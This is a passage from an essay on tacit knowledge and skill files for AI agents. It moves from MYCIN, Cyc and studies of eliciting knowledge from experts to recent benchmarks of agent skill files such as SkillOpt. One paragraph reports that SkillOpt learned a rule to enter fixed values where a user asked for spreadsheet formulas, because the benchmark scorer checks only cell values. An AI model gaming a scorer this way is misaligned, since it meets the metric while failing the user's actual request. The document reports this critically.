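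Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know who had written each one, or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator judged it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight evaluators | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
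|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65.0 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60.0 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60.0 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30.0 | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that it performed about as well as a good specialist, not that it was better. Yu and colleagues call the small sample of ten cases their main limitation. The evaluators also often disagreed with one another, so no prescriber could have scored close to 100%. For one patient, MYCIN and four evaluators chose penicillin alone, while the other four evaluators wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's prescription.

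Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that rules cannot get beyond a beginner's level. The medical student, who had just finished six weeks of training in infectious diseases, got less than half the program's score. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's success to its detailed rules, systematic approach and up-to-date knowledge. It never overlooked a rare disease, and for one case it recommended a drug combination that had appeared only in recent specialist journals. A good written record can provide these advantages without the program thinking like a physician.

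The Dreyfus brothers could reply that the contest used written cases. Someone else had already examined the patients, noticed what was unusual and written it down. In one case, an important clue to the diagnosis was purple spots that a person had seen on the patient's skin. MYCIN would have treated the right infection even without that clue, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid, but it could not have examined anyone. The evaluation covers the part of a specialist's work that comes after someone has put the facts into words.

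### What the rules could not teach

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the assumption that the rules held a specialist's knowledge and that medical students could therefore learn from them. He found that the rules lacked much of what a student needs.

His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule omits this explanation, which isn't needed for routine prescribing because the chemistry and people's dislike of discoloured teeth are the same in every case. Steps that never vary can be left out of a rule without changing its answers. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar omission in a rule that pairs two antibiotics against *Pseudomonas* but doesn't mention that the drugs reinforce each other.

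The missing steps matter when one of them varies. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would help, a physician who knows the reason for the rule can decide that treating the infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth. MYCIN cannot make that judgment because it has only the prohibition. Clancey also recalls an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients usually caught the disease by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of such a case, but a rule that links the disease to travel does not cover it.

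MYCIN's rules also left the diagnostic strategy implicit. When several rules applied to the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, so it asked about alcoholism before corticosteroids because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. But the order of conditions within a rule often reflected a strategy. The corticosteroid rule checked for meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, which is how a physician narrows down a diagnosis. The alcoholism rule first checked that the patient was over 17, so that the program would not ask about a small child's drinking. A student watching the questions could not tell which parts of their order were arbitrary and which were deliberate.

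Most of this could be put into words. Clancey and colleagues rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, in which the strategy was written separately as general instructions, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. But they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for. The reasons for individual rules were harder to get. Physicians who followed a rule often could not explain why it was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they normally took.

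The Dreyfus brothers seem to have been right on this point, and Clancey accepts something like it. He argues that physicians use causal principles to check that a conclusion is coherent and fall back on them in strange cases, but do not rely on them for everyday diagnosis. A student who reasoned from first principles every time would be slow. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had also changed his view of explanations of rules. He writes that they help a later reader see why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

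A file can therefore tell an agent enough to follow its rules but too little to know when to depart from them. The spreadsheet file that hindered Gemini 3.5 Flash had this problem. Its one-line rule for commands suited the small model that had written it, much as the tetracycline rule suits an ordinary infection. If the file had explained that the rule was there to prevent the small model's mistakes, Gemini would have had a reason to ignore it, although models do not always act on such explanations.

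### Copying a laser from documents

MYCIN's developers could at least go back to the people who wrote its rules. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied people who wanted to copy a device from its documentation. The device was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The Canadian defence laboratory that developed it announced it in 1970. It was not large or very expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

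In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists at length. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. Nobody he spoke to had made a TEA laser work from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Many needed repeated visits.

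Some gaps in the documents were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove that its authors did the work but never enough for others to repeat it. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

Other gaps existed because the builders did not know what made their own lasers work; one builder had four contradictory theories. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A visitor to a working laboratory would see it on a metal frame close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally leave it on the bench, and the lead would be too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but it did not show that the lead's length mattered.

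Documents could also convey too much precision. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it lost about six months and £2,000. But another laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

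Collins shows only that the documents of the time did not suffice, which leaves open whether a better one could have. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. A later one gave scale drawings, coordinates, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and when Collins published his study, an American university was trying to build a laser from it. Even then, the team began by telephoning its authors about the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

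By Collins's later classification, the lead and the banister rail are examples of relational tacit knowledge. Each can be explained in a sentence once someone realises that it matters, but that realisation can take a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how well sapphire crystals sustain a vibration. Western laboratories tried for years to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in 1999, about two decades after the originals. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to knowledge that had not reached them.

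### What a language model changes

Clancey notes that MYCIN's knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A language model already knows this and the chemistry of tetracycline. Given only the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, it can supply the reason and recognise an emergency that justifies breaking the rule. An author writing for a language model can therefore leave out most of what Clancey had to put back.

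This covers a large part of relational tacit knowledge, the part an author leaves unsaid but other people have written down. It does not supply what nobody has recorded. In 1971 no text explained that the capacitor lead had to be short, so a model trained on every physics journal of the day would have had no better information than the British laboratories. General knowledge might not have helped with the electrodes either. The laboratory that failed had drawn a sensible conclusion from exact equations, and a model with broad general knowledge might draw the same one.

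An agent can make up for some of this by trying things out. On a computer, a failed attempt often takes seconds and produces an error message, and the files that Guo and colleagues and Tang and colleagues derived from agents' runs record such attempts. The laser builders also learned by trial and error, but each trial took weeks, and they could tell little from a dead laser about why it had failed. Experiment is a good substitute for a missing explanation only where trials are quick and failures are visible. It also does little to uncover a secret, such as a company's private reason for rejecting a certain kind of contract.

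An agent that works with files and commands has not acquired somatic knowledge, but its tasks rarely call for it, just as MYCIN did not have to examine a patient. If a task requires manual work, a model can tell a person what to do, but the person still has to be able to do it. But a physical skill that is difficult for people may not be necessary to the result. Machining electrodes to a fine tolerance takes skill, and the banister rail made that skill unnecessary. Machines may avoid the need for other bodily skills in similar ways, for example by using a sensor in place of a trained touch.

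Collective knowledge is the most disputed of the three. In his laser paper, Collins illustrates it with the letter *x* in algebra. A competent user knows that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, that a capital X may mean something else, and that *x* can stand for different numbers in different problems. Trying to write all this down would produce a list of every use so far, which would still not determine what *x* means in the next one. People learn how to use the symbol by taking part in a community that uses it.

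Language models use *x* correctly without having been given the list. They learned from a vast number of examples, which is closer to how the Dreyfus brothers say people become experts than to how MYCIN was built. According to Taber's review of Collins's book, Collins sees individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. If he is right, a model trained on much of what a society has written may be drawing on the same knowledge.

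However, the British physicists belonged to the community and had read its literature, and they still had to see a laser in person. Much of a community's knowledge is never written down, and some of it changes after a model's training ends. A model can predict fairly well what most physicians mean by an "adequate" dose, but it won't account for the physicians at one hospital having come to use the word more strictly unless somebody supplies that information. A skill file can do so in one line, which makes the difference relational after all, but only if the file's author has noticed the difference, and people rarely notice a convention that everyone around them shares.

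## Getting knowledge out of experts and out of models

Somebody else has to draw out the knowledge that an expert uses without noticing. The builders of expert systems found this the slowest part of their work and called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. One inference engine could work in many fields, but each new field needed its own rules.

In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt gives several reasons why it was hard to get knowledge out of experts. The engineers who built the systems rarely knew the field, and textbooks often did not help because much expertise comes from practice. Experts were scarce and expensive. The knowledge a program needed was often spread over several people, who did not always agree. Many experts had also practised for so long that they no longer knew what they did or why.

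Drawing on the experience of a company that built expert systems, D'Agapeyeff writes in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that elicitation can be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. Procedures that staff already explain to every new colleague are probably fairly simple to elicit, and many public skill files contain procedures of this kind.

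### Interviews

Most projects began with an interview. In the structured form that Shadbolt describes, the expert first spends about ten minutes outlining the task, its possible outcomes and the main rules that lead to them. The interviewer then asks a fixed set of questions about each rule. Asking why the expert would do something turns a statement into a rule. Asking when shows how general the rule is, and asking what they would do if a condition were false produces further rules. Asking about an unusual case brings out exceptions. The interviewer continues until the expert has nothing to add.

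In one of Shadbolt's transcripts, a geologist identifying a rock wants to look at its grain size. Asked why, the geologist explains that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The interviewer can turn this into a rule:

> IF the grain size is large,
> THEN the rock is plutonic (formed deep underground).

When asked whether there is anything besides coarse and fine grains, the geologist adds glasses, which cooled too fast to form a visible structure. Without that question, the rules would have left glasses out.

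An interviewer can learn only what the expert can put into words, and some of that is unreliable. Shadbolt reports that experts commonly give a valid decision followed by a spurious account of how they reached it. Compton and Jansen, who developed ripple-down rules, a method of correcting rules case by case, made the stronger claim that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, they justify it, and they fit the justification to the case in front of them. If so, an interviewer who records the justification as a general rule applies it more widely than the expert had reason to.

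### Thinking aloud on real cases

Another approach is to record experts while they solve real problems and describe what they are doing. An analyst then transcribes the recording and picks out the facts, actions and inferences. A second expert can provide the commentary instead, or the first can add it later while watching a recording.

Another geologist, quoted by Shadbolt, picks up a specimen, notes its coarse grain and large crystals, and immediately identifies it as Shap granite. The geologist knows it because it is a typical teaching specimen that everybody in the field has seen. The geologist then describes its feldspar, quartz and mica at length. An analyst could write a plausible rule based on those minerals, but the geologist had recognised the rock before listing most of them, as Compton and Jansen's account would predict.

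Thinking aloud is tiring, and experts usually have time for only a few cases. It can also worsen the performance it is meant to reveal, as when drivers who attend to every gear change drive worse.

Rare cases may never come up while an analyst is watching. The critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues developed and used in fields such as firefighting, starts from a difficult incident that the expert remembers. The interviewer goes through the incident with the expert three times. On the first pass, they establish a timeline and identify the points at which the expert made a decision. On the second, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard and knew at each point. On the third, the interviewer asks what would have happened if some feature had been different, and where a novice would have gone wrong. A session takes about two hours. The method depends on memory, and experts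 with heavy workloads sometimes merge several incidents into one.

### Sorting cards and asking questions

Some methods use tasks that experts never do at work. For a card sort, Shadbolt gave a geologist 18 cards, each naming an igneous rock. The geologist sorted them into piles, named each pile, and sorted them again by a different property. Seven rounds covered grain size, colour, where the rock formed, density, and olivine, quartz and silica content. Combining the piles gives a rule for each rock. Andesite is fine-grained, medium in colour and density, and formed at the surface, with no olivine, possibly some quartz, and less than 68% silica. The rule is long because many of its conditions overlap; a fine grain, for example, already suggests the rock formed at the surface.

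In a related method, the repertory grid, the expert rates each item on a set of scales. In laddering, the expert and the interviewer draw a map of the field together. The interviewer asks the expert to give examples of a class, say what several items have in common, and name the key difference between two items.

In the limited-information task, also called twenty questions, the interviewer tells the expert almost nothing about a problem, and the expert has to ask for the facts. A specialist in lighting for factory inspection asked about the material, the size of the object and the number of surfaces to inspect. When the specialist learned that the inspector was looking for pencil marks on dark wood, he or she immediately identified contrast as the problem. The order of the questions shows which facts the expert considers first, and a description of the job may leave this out. The interviewer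 has to know the field well enough to answer.

The results of a single session need checking, whatever the method. In Shadbolt's examples, dacite is a fine-grained rock in the card sort and a medium-grained one in the laddering session. A knowledge base built from both sessions would contradict itself, whether one geologist was inconsistent or two disagreed.

### Comparing the methods

In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared structured interviews, thinking aloud, card sorts and laddering. They tested eight archaeologists who identified flint tools and eight who identified pottery. Each expert was interviewed or thought aloud, and then did a card sort or laddering. The researchers turned every session into IF-THEN rules and divided the number of conditions in the rules by the time spent on the session and on writing up the rules. Shadbolt,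 O'Hara and Crow (1999) review this experiment and related ones in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*.

Thinking aloud was the least efficient method, and the two artificial tasks, card sorting and laddering, did well. But the efficiency measure favours these two tasks because their output is already half-organised and takes less time to write up. It also scores a rule with seven overlapping conditions higher than a rule with only the two that matter. Thinking aloud did produce knowledge that was hard to get in other ways. Nearly all the experiments in the series used identification or diagnosis, so they do not show how well sorting works for a task such as design.

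An expert's opinion of an elicitation method does not predict its value, according to Shadbolt, who cites *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues). That study tried interviews, twenty questions and card sorts on industrial lighting. Experts often feel they are doing badly at card sorting when it is yielding as much as an interview. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues) analysed methods from several research traditions. Shadbolt cites it to suggest that each method may bring out different kinds of knowledge, which is a reason to use more than one.

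An earlier experiment with 32 geology students offers the most useful result for anyone planning to write a skill file after one conversation with an expert. Students can stand in for experts when the task is basic enough, and their teachers can supply a complete account for comparison. Shadbolt and colleagues report that an individual student's sessions covered only about 30% of the field, although the 32 students together covered it well. The students rarely misidentified a rock while thinking aloud, so they had the knowledge, but the sessions did not bring most of it out.

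### What experts leave out

Surgeons have studied the same problem because they teach by demonstration. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a junior trainee. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible.

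An investigator then interviewed each surgeon in detail about the recording. This is cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding the decisions behind visible actions. The interviews produced a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as whether the bowel is clean enough and how hard one can push without causing harm. The researchers compared the original lessons with both lists:

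| Surgeon | Steps mentioned (%) | Steps with an explanation of how to do them (%) | Decisions described (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 50 | 43 |
| B | 46 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 26 | 38 |

Three surgeons are a small sample, and a surgeon teaching during a procedure has to attend to other things as well. The checklist also merged the views of all three, so it may count a step as omitted when a surgeon considered it unimportant. On the other hand, it contains only what at least one of them eventually said, so anything that all three also left out of the interviews does not count as an omission.

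*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) repeats the exercise for cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. Three experts taught the procedure, and three more surgeons helped the researchers compile a full list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. When the same experts described the procedure from memory in an interview outside the operating room, they covered 44% of the list unprompted and 66% with prompting.

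The improvement shows that good questions could draw out much of the missing knowledge. But an expert who had answered all the questions still left out a third of the list, which is a reason to interview several people. This takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise.

An expert who writes a skill file alone has no interviewer, and the surgeons' results suggest that the file will cover the visible steps better than the decisions between them. A language model can supply the steps that any textbook describes, but it has less information about the choices the expert made without noticing.

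### Files that models write for themselves

A model has read far more than any expert and can write a file in minutes, so it might seem to remove the bottleneck. Li and colleagues tested this with three agents, each in its own developer's harness. In a first session, an agent received the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills. Its instructions were to write reusable skill files and not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those files. The pass rates, in percent, were:

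| Agent | No files | Files written by the agent | Files curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Compared with having no files, the agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own files and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with the curated files.

Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, mostly ones with extreme results, and found three causes. One was that many agents never used the files. In ten of the twelve runs they checked in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session did not open or mention the files.

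Writing also took time away from the task. In Claude Code, both sessions ran within one trial. On a task that required converting a 3D model, the first session produced a correct result and checked it. It saved the result in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and it was still writing the skill file when the trial ended.

Last, some files stated errors as fact. One for calculating the mass of a scanned object said that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The curated file warns against this assumption. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without question and got a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. Even this example is less clear than it looks, because the benchmark later changed its test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

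Li and colleagues caution that the result combines the effects of file quality, failure to find the files, and interference between sessions. These three causes do not fully explain it. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents wrote the files in advance, so writing them could not take time from the task. A file that an agent never opens should not change the pass rate, yet these two agents lost more than 11 points. The experiment is good evidence that agents do not produce useful files in this way, but weaker evidence that the files' contents lowered the pass rate.

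The comparison with people was also uneven, because Li and colleagues selected both the curated files and the tasks in ways that favoured the curated files. The agents had to write their own files without attempting the task, and nobody checked whether the agents' files helped before using them.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of untried files. GPT-5.5 wrote one file for each of six benchmarks from a general description of the tasks. The researchers put the text directly into the instructions of seven models, so no model could overlook it or lose time writing it. The average gain over all models and benchmarks was about 5 points, but individual results ranged from a gain of 41 to a loss of 30. On questions about office documents, the file raised GPT-5.5's score from 33.1% to 51.7% and cut GPT-5.4's from 50.0% to 20.4%, a difference that would be hard to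 predict by reading the file.

### Testing every edit

SkillOpt, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, finds out by trying. It treats the skill file as something to train, while the agent's model stays the same. The researchers first divide the available tasks into three groups: training tasks to learn from, selection tasks to judge changes, and test tasks that they keep back until the end. The procedure is as follows:

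1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks, usually 40, with the current file. An automatic scorer marks each attempt.
2. A second model, the optimizer, reads the logs in small groups, with failures and successes separate. It proposes passages to add, delete or replace.
3. The optimizer merges the proposals, ranks them and keeps a few, by default no more than four.
4. The agent attempts the selection tasks with the edited file. If the average score is strictly higher than before, the new file replaces the old one. Otherwise the old file stays, and the optimizer receives a record of the failed edit so that it can avoid repeating it.
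5. After each pass through the training tasks, the optimizer compares how the previous and current files did on the same tasks and proposes longer-term advice, which must pass the same test.

In symbols, if *s* is the current file and *s′* the edited one, the program accepts *s′* only when

> average score on selection tasks with *s′* > average score on selection tasks with *s*.

SkillOpt uses a test similar to the one Tang and colleagues used, but also limits the size of each change and keeps a record of failed edits.

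The benchmarks cover search questions, spreadsheets, office documents, scanned documents, mathematics and simulated household chores. The table averages the results over all six. The last three columns show the gain in points over having no file:

| Model | No file (%) | File by a human expert | Untested file by GPT-5.5 | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7 | 7.6 | −0.2 | 12.7 |
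| GPT-5.2 | 51.3 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.9 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 30.7 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 55.9 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.6 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 19.2 |

Small models gained a great deal. On the household chores, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 30.6% to 81.3%. GPT-5.4-nano with its SkillOpt files averaged 57.4%, nearly the same as GPT-5.5 without files. When GPT-5.5 had files too, it reached 82.3%, and most of the gap returned, as on SkillsBench.

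The human experts' files did worse than SkillOpt's for every model, and on the household chores they lowered the scores of six of the seven models. But the human files were short, at most 516 tokens, and the experts did not revise them after seeing the agents fail, so the results do not show that people write worse files than models do. An expert given the same logs and number of attempts as SkillOpt might do as well or better.

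### Where the knowledge comes from

A strong optimizer could simply be passing its own knowledge to a weaker agent. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-5.5 as the optimizer with the model that was doing the tasks. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-nano improved from 23.5% to 35.4% with itself as the optimizer and to 42.5% with GPT-5.5. On search questions, it improved from 55.8% to 69.9% with itself and to 74.8% with GPT-5.5. Across these results and the equivalent ones for GPT-5.4-mini, using the same model as optimizer produced 56% to 74% of the gain from using GPT-5.5, so most of the improvement did not require a stronger optimizer.

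The number of scored tasks also matters. GPT-5.5 reached 47.5% on spreadsheets with one training example, 69.0% with a fifth of the training tasks, and 78.0% with all of them. Its score on search questions rose much less, from 81.0% to about 84%, perhaps because it was already good at them.

The final files for GPT-5.5 contained only one to four accepted edits and were 379 to 1,995 tokens long. A single edit accounted for the whole 39-point gain on office documents. The optimizer proposed far more edits than were accepted, so most plausible advice evidently did not help. In their main comparison of the method's components, Yang and colleagues remove the limit on edits, the record of failures and the longer-term advice, but not the acceptance test, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from that test.

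The files transferred partly to other models, tools and problem sets, and no transferred file lowered a score. A spreadsheet file trained with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points, compared with 11.4 for a file trained with GPT-5.4-mini itself. The same file raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by only 3.0 points, compared with 19.0 for a file trained with GPT-5.4-nano. A spreadsheet file that GPT-5.5 developed in Codex raised its score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly above the result of training there, but a mathematics file moved from Codex to Claude Code added only 1.6 points. A file trained on one set of competition mathematics problems added 1.3 to 3.7 points on another.

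An expert asked to describe a procedure omits the decisions that have become automatic. SkillOpt does not depend on anyone remembering them, because if the file lacks an important step, the agent fails, the score reflects the failure, and the optimizer can search the log for the cause. Knowledge is therefore easiest to obtain where a program can check success quickly and cheaply. This is true of much software and data work, and of part of computer security, where a program can often confirm that a flaw is real.

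### What is left for human experts

Many fields have no such check. Judging MYCIN's prescriptions for ten patients took eight specialists, and they often disagreed. For the household chores, SkillOpt had to run 140 selection tasks on every proposed file, which would be impractical with human judges. Some outcomes, such as whether a contract holds up in a dispute, take years to appear. Yang and colleagues leave for future work the open-ended tasks that have no automatic score.

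A person also has to decide what counts as success. One rule SkillOpt found for spreadsheets is to calculate results and enter them as fixed values, even if the request mentions a formula. The benchmark's scorer reads the values in the cells, so the rule raises the score. But a user who asked for a formula probably wanted results that update when the data changes. An accountant would see the problem at once, while more training against the same scorer would only reinforce the rule.

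Experts are also still needed for facts that trials cannot reveal, such as one hospital's stricter use of the word "adequate", and for rare cases missing from the training tasks. The critical decision method suits these rare cases because it starts from incidents the expert has experienced. For other knowledge, it may be better to show experts an agent's finished work than to ask how they would have done it. The geologist who recognised Shap granite on sight could have corrected a wrong label just as quickly, without knowing how they recognised the rock.

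## When the file does not fit the task

An expert's rules cover the cases the expert had in mind, but sooner or later someone applies them to a different one. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

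MYCIN could not allow for this because it had no way to represent it. Its rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but had no terms for illness, death, doctors or hospitals. The program also did not predict what a treatment would do, so a physician could not ask what might go wrong after a dose of penicillin. A programmer could have added a rule about replacing fluids in cholera, but it would have covered only cholera. The program would still have lacked the general idea that a patient can be dying of fluid loss while a drug is killing the bacteria. McCarthy thought that expressing such everyday knowledge about simultaneous events in a program was a major unsolved problem.

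McCarthy called programs like this brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned and usually do not recognise their own limits. In the cholera case, MYCIN lacked common sense about what happens to sick people and gave no sign that the patient needed more than an antibiotic. Fixing the first fault would take an enormous amount of knowledge, but fixing the second might take one sentence. A reminder after every recommendation that MYCIN chose only antibiotics would have made the program safer to use without adding any medical knowledge.

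MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" if a physician entered an organism that was not on its list, such as the newly discovered *Legionella*. But it had no check for situations that its rules did not cover when it recognized every word the physician entered.

How much this mattered in practice is unclear. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, and McCarthy was unsure whether MYCIN needed common sense as long as its user had some. The experts he consulted disagreed about selling the program to doctors. Some would have accepted this if someone kept the program up to date, while others thought it was far from usable because it had no way to detect cases beyond its limits. An AI agent that works unattended has no physician to supply the missing common sense.

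### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, set out in 1984 to supply the missing common sense by writing it down. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote McCarthy on brittleness and argue that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge. This consists of facts found in an encyclopedia, what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, and knowledge from distant fields, which people use by analogy. A doctor might think of an infection as an invasion, with bacteria as soldiers and drugs as weapons. If Lenat's system, Cyc, contained a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest that someone write one.

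Lenat and colleagues expected the same store of knowledge to ease the acquisition bottleneck. As the store grew, a new piece of knowledge would be more likely to resemble an existing one, which a person could copy and edit.

*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, acknowledges that expert systems cannot detect the limits of their own knowledge. But it attributes their brittleness mainly to missing common-sense facts, such as that inanimate objects do not get diseases. Cyc was mostly an attempt to supply such facts.

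By 1995 the Cyc project had taken about a hundred person-years. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports that the team had written about a million statements by hand. One was that you have to be awake to eat, and another was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The second is wrong during surgery and in the dark, so the builders attached each statement to one or more contexts, which list assumptions such as adequate light. Contexts record where a piece of knowledge applies, so Cyc partly addressed the problem of limits. The builders also gave up numerical certainty factors like MYCIN's, because the numbers became unmanageable with dozens of people making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules.

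Lenat intended the million statements as a start and expected Cyc to learn the rest largely by reading. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, the essay *Cyc*, reports that it eventually reached 30 million rules after four decades, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essay, adds that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Wolfram never managed to use Cyc but is kinder to it, calling it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023).

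Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for financial firms that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. A program with rules only about trading would have missed the connection. But the company still had to interview experts and read through documents for each new use, so 30 years of general knowledge had not removed the bottleneck. Yuxi Liu also complains that the company was secretive, which makes it hard to judge how much less brittle these systems were than ordinary ones.

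### A reader that can manage without the file

A current language model already has much of the common sense that Lenat's team typed in, and would very probably add fluids to MYCIN's advice on cholera. The limits of written knowledge still cause problems, but different ones. MYCIN could do nothing without its rules, whereas the agents in SkillsBench passed about a third of their runs without any files. An agent often has a workable approach of its own, and a file that does not suit the task can make it abandon that approach and do worse than it would with no file.

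Li and colleagues found that 13 of their 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skill files than without. They compared logs from the two conditions and identified three ways the files hurt performance.

Some files prescribed a needlessly complicated procedure. On two control problems, one of them a car's adaptive cruise control, the files directed agents to elaborate optimisation methods that were correct in principle. Agents worked on these instead of simpler methods that could have produced a valid answer, and the pass rate on each task fell by 5.6 points.

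Other files replaced a default method that worked better. Agents were better at scheduling exams and at translating a program from Python to Scala when they wrote and debugged code in their usual way. Following a general recipe instead lowered their scores by 7.4 points on the exams and 1.9 on the translation.

In the remaining cases, a file committed the agent to a tool or format the agent could not debug. The pass rate fell by 7.4 points on one such task, which used Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic, and by 5.6 points on another, which involved grouping clouds on Mars. When the tool failed, the agent could run out of options before producing anything correct.

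These drops are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so a fall of 7.4 points means four fewer passes, and a fall of 1.9 points means one. Among 87 tasks, several would show changes of this size by chance even if the files had no effect. The logs are good evidence of how a file can mislead an agent, but the count of 13 is weak evidence of how often this happens. It may happen more often in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose good files and matched them to the tasks.

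### Choosing, finding and adapting

In ordinary use, nobody gives the agent the right three files. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit remains without this help. They collected 34,198 real skill files from public sources, removing duplicates and badly formed files, and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks three times in each of several settings. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, each in a different harness. The table gives pass rates in percent. "Curated" files are the ones SkillsBench supplies for the task.

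| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated files, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated files, agent decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a library that includes the curated files | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the library without the curated files | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No files | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

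Claude's gain from the files fell from 20 points to 3. Liu and colleagues divide this loss among choosing a file, finding it, and adapting one written for another purpose.

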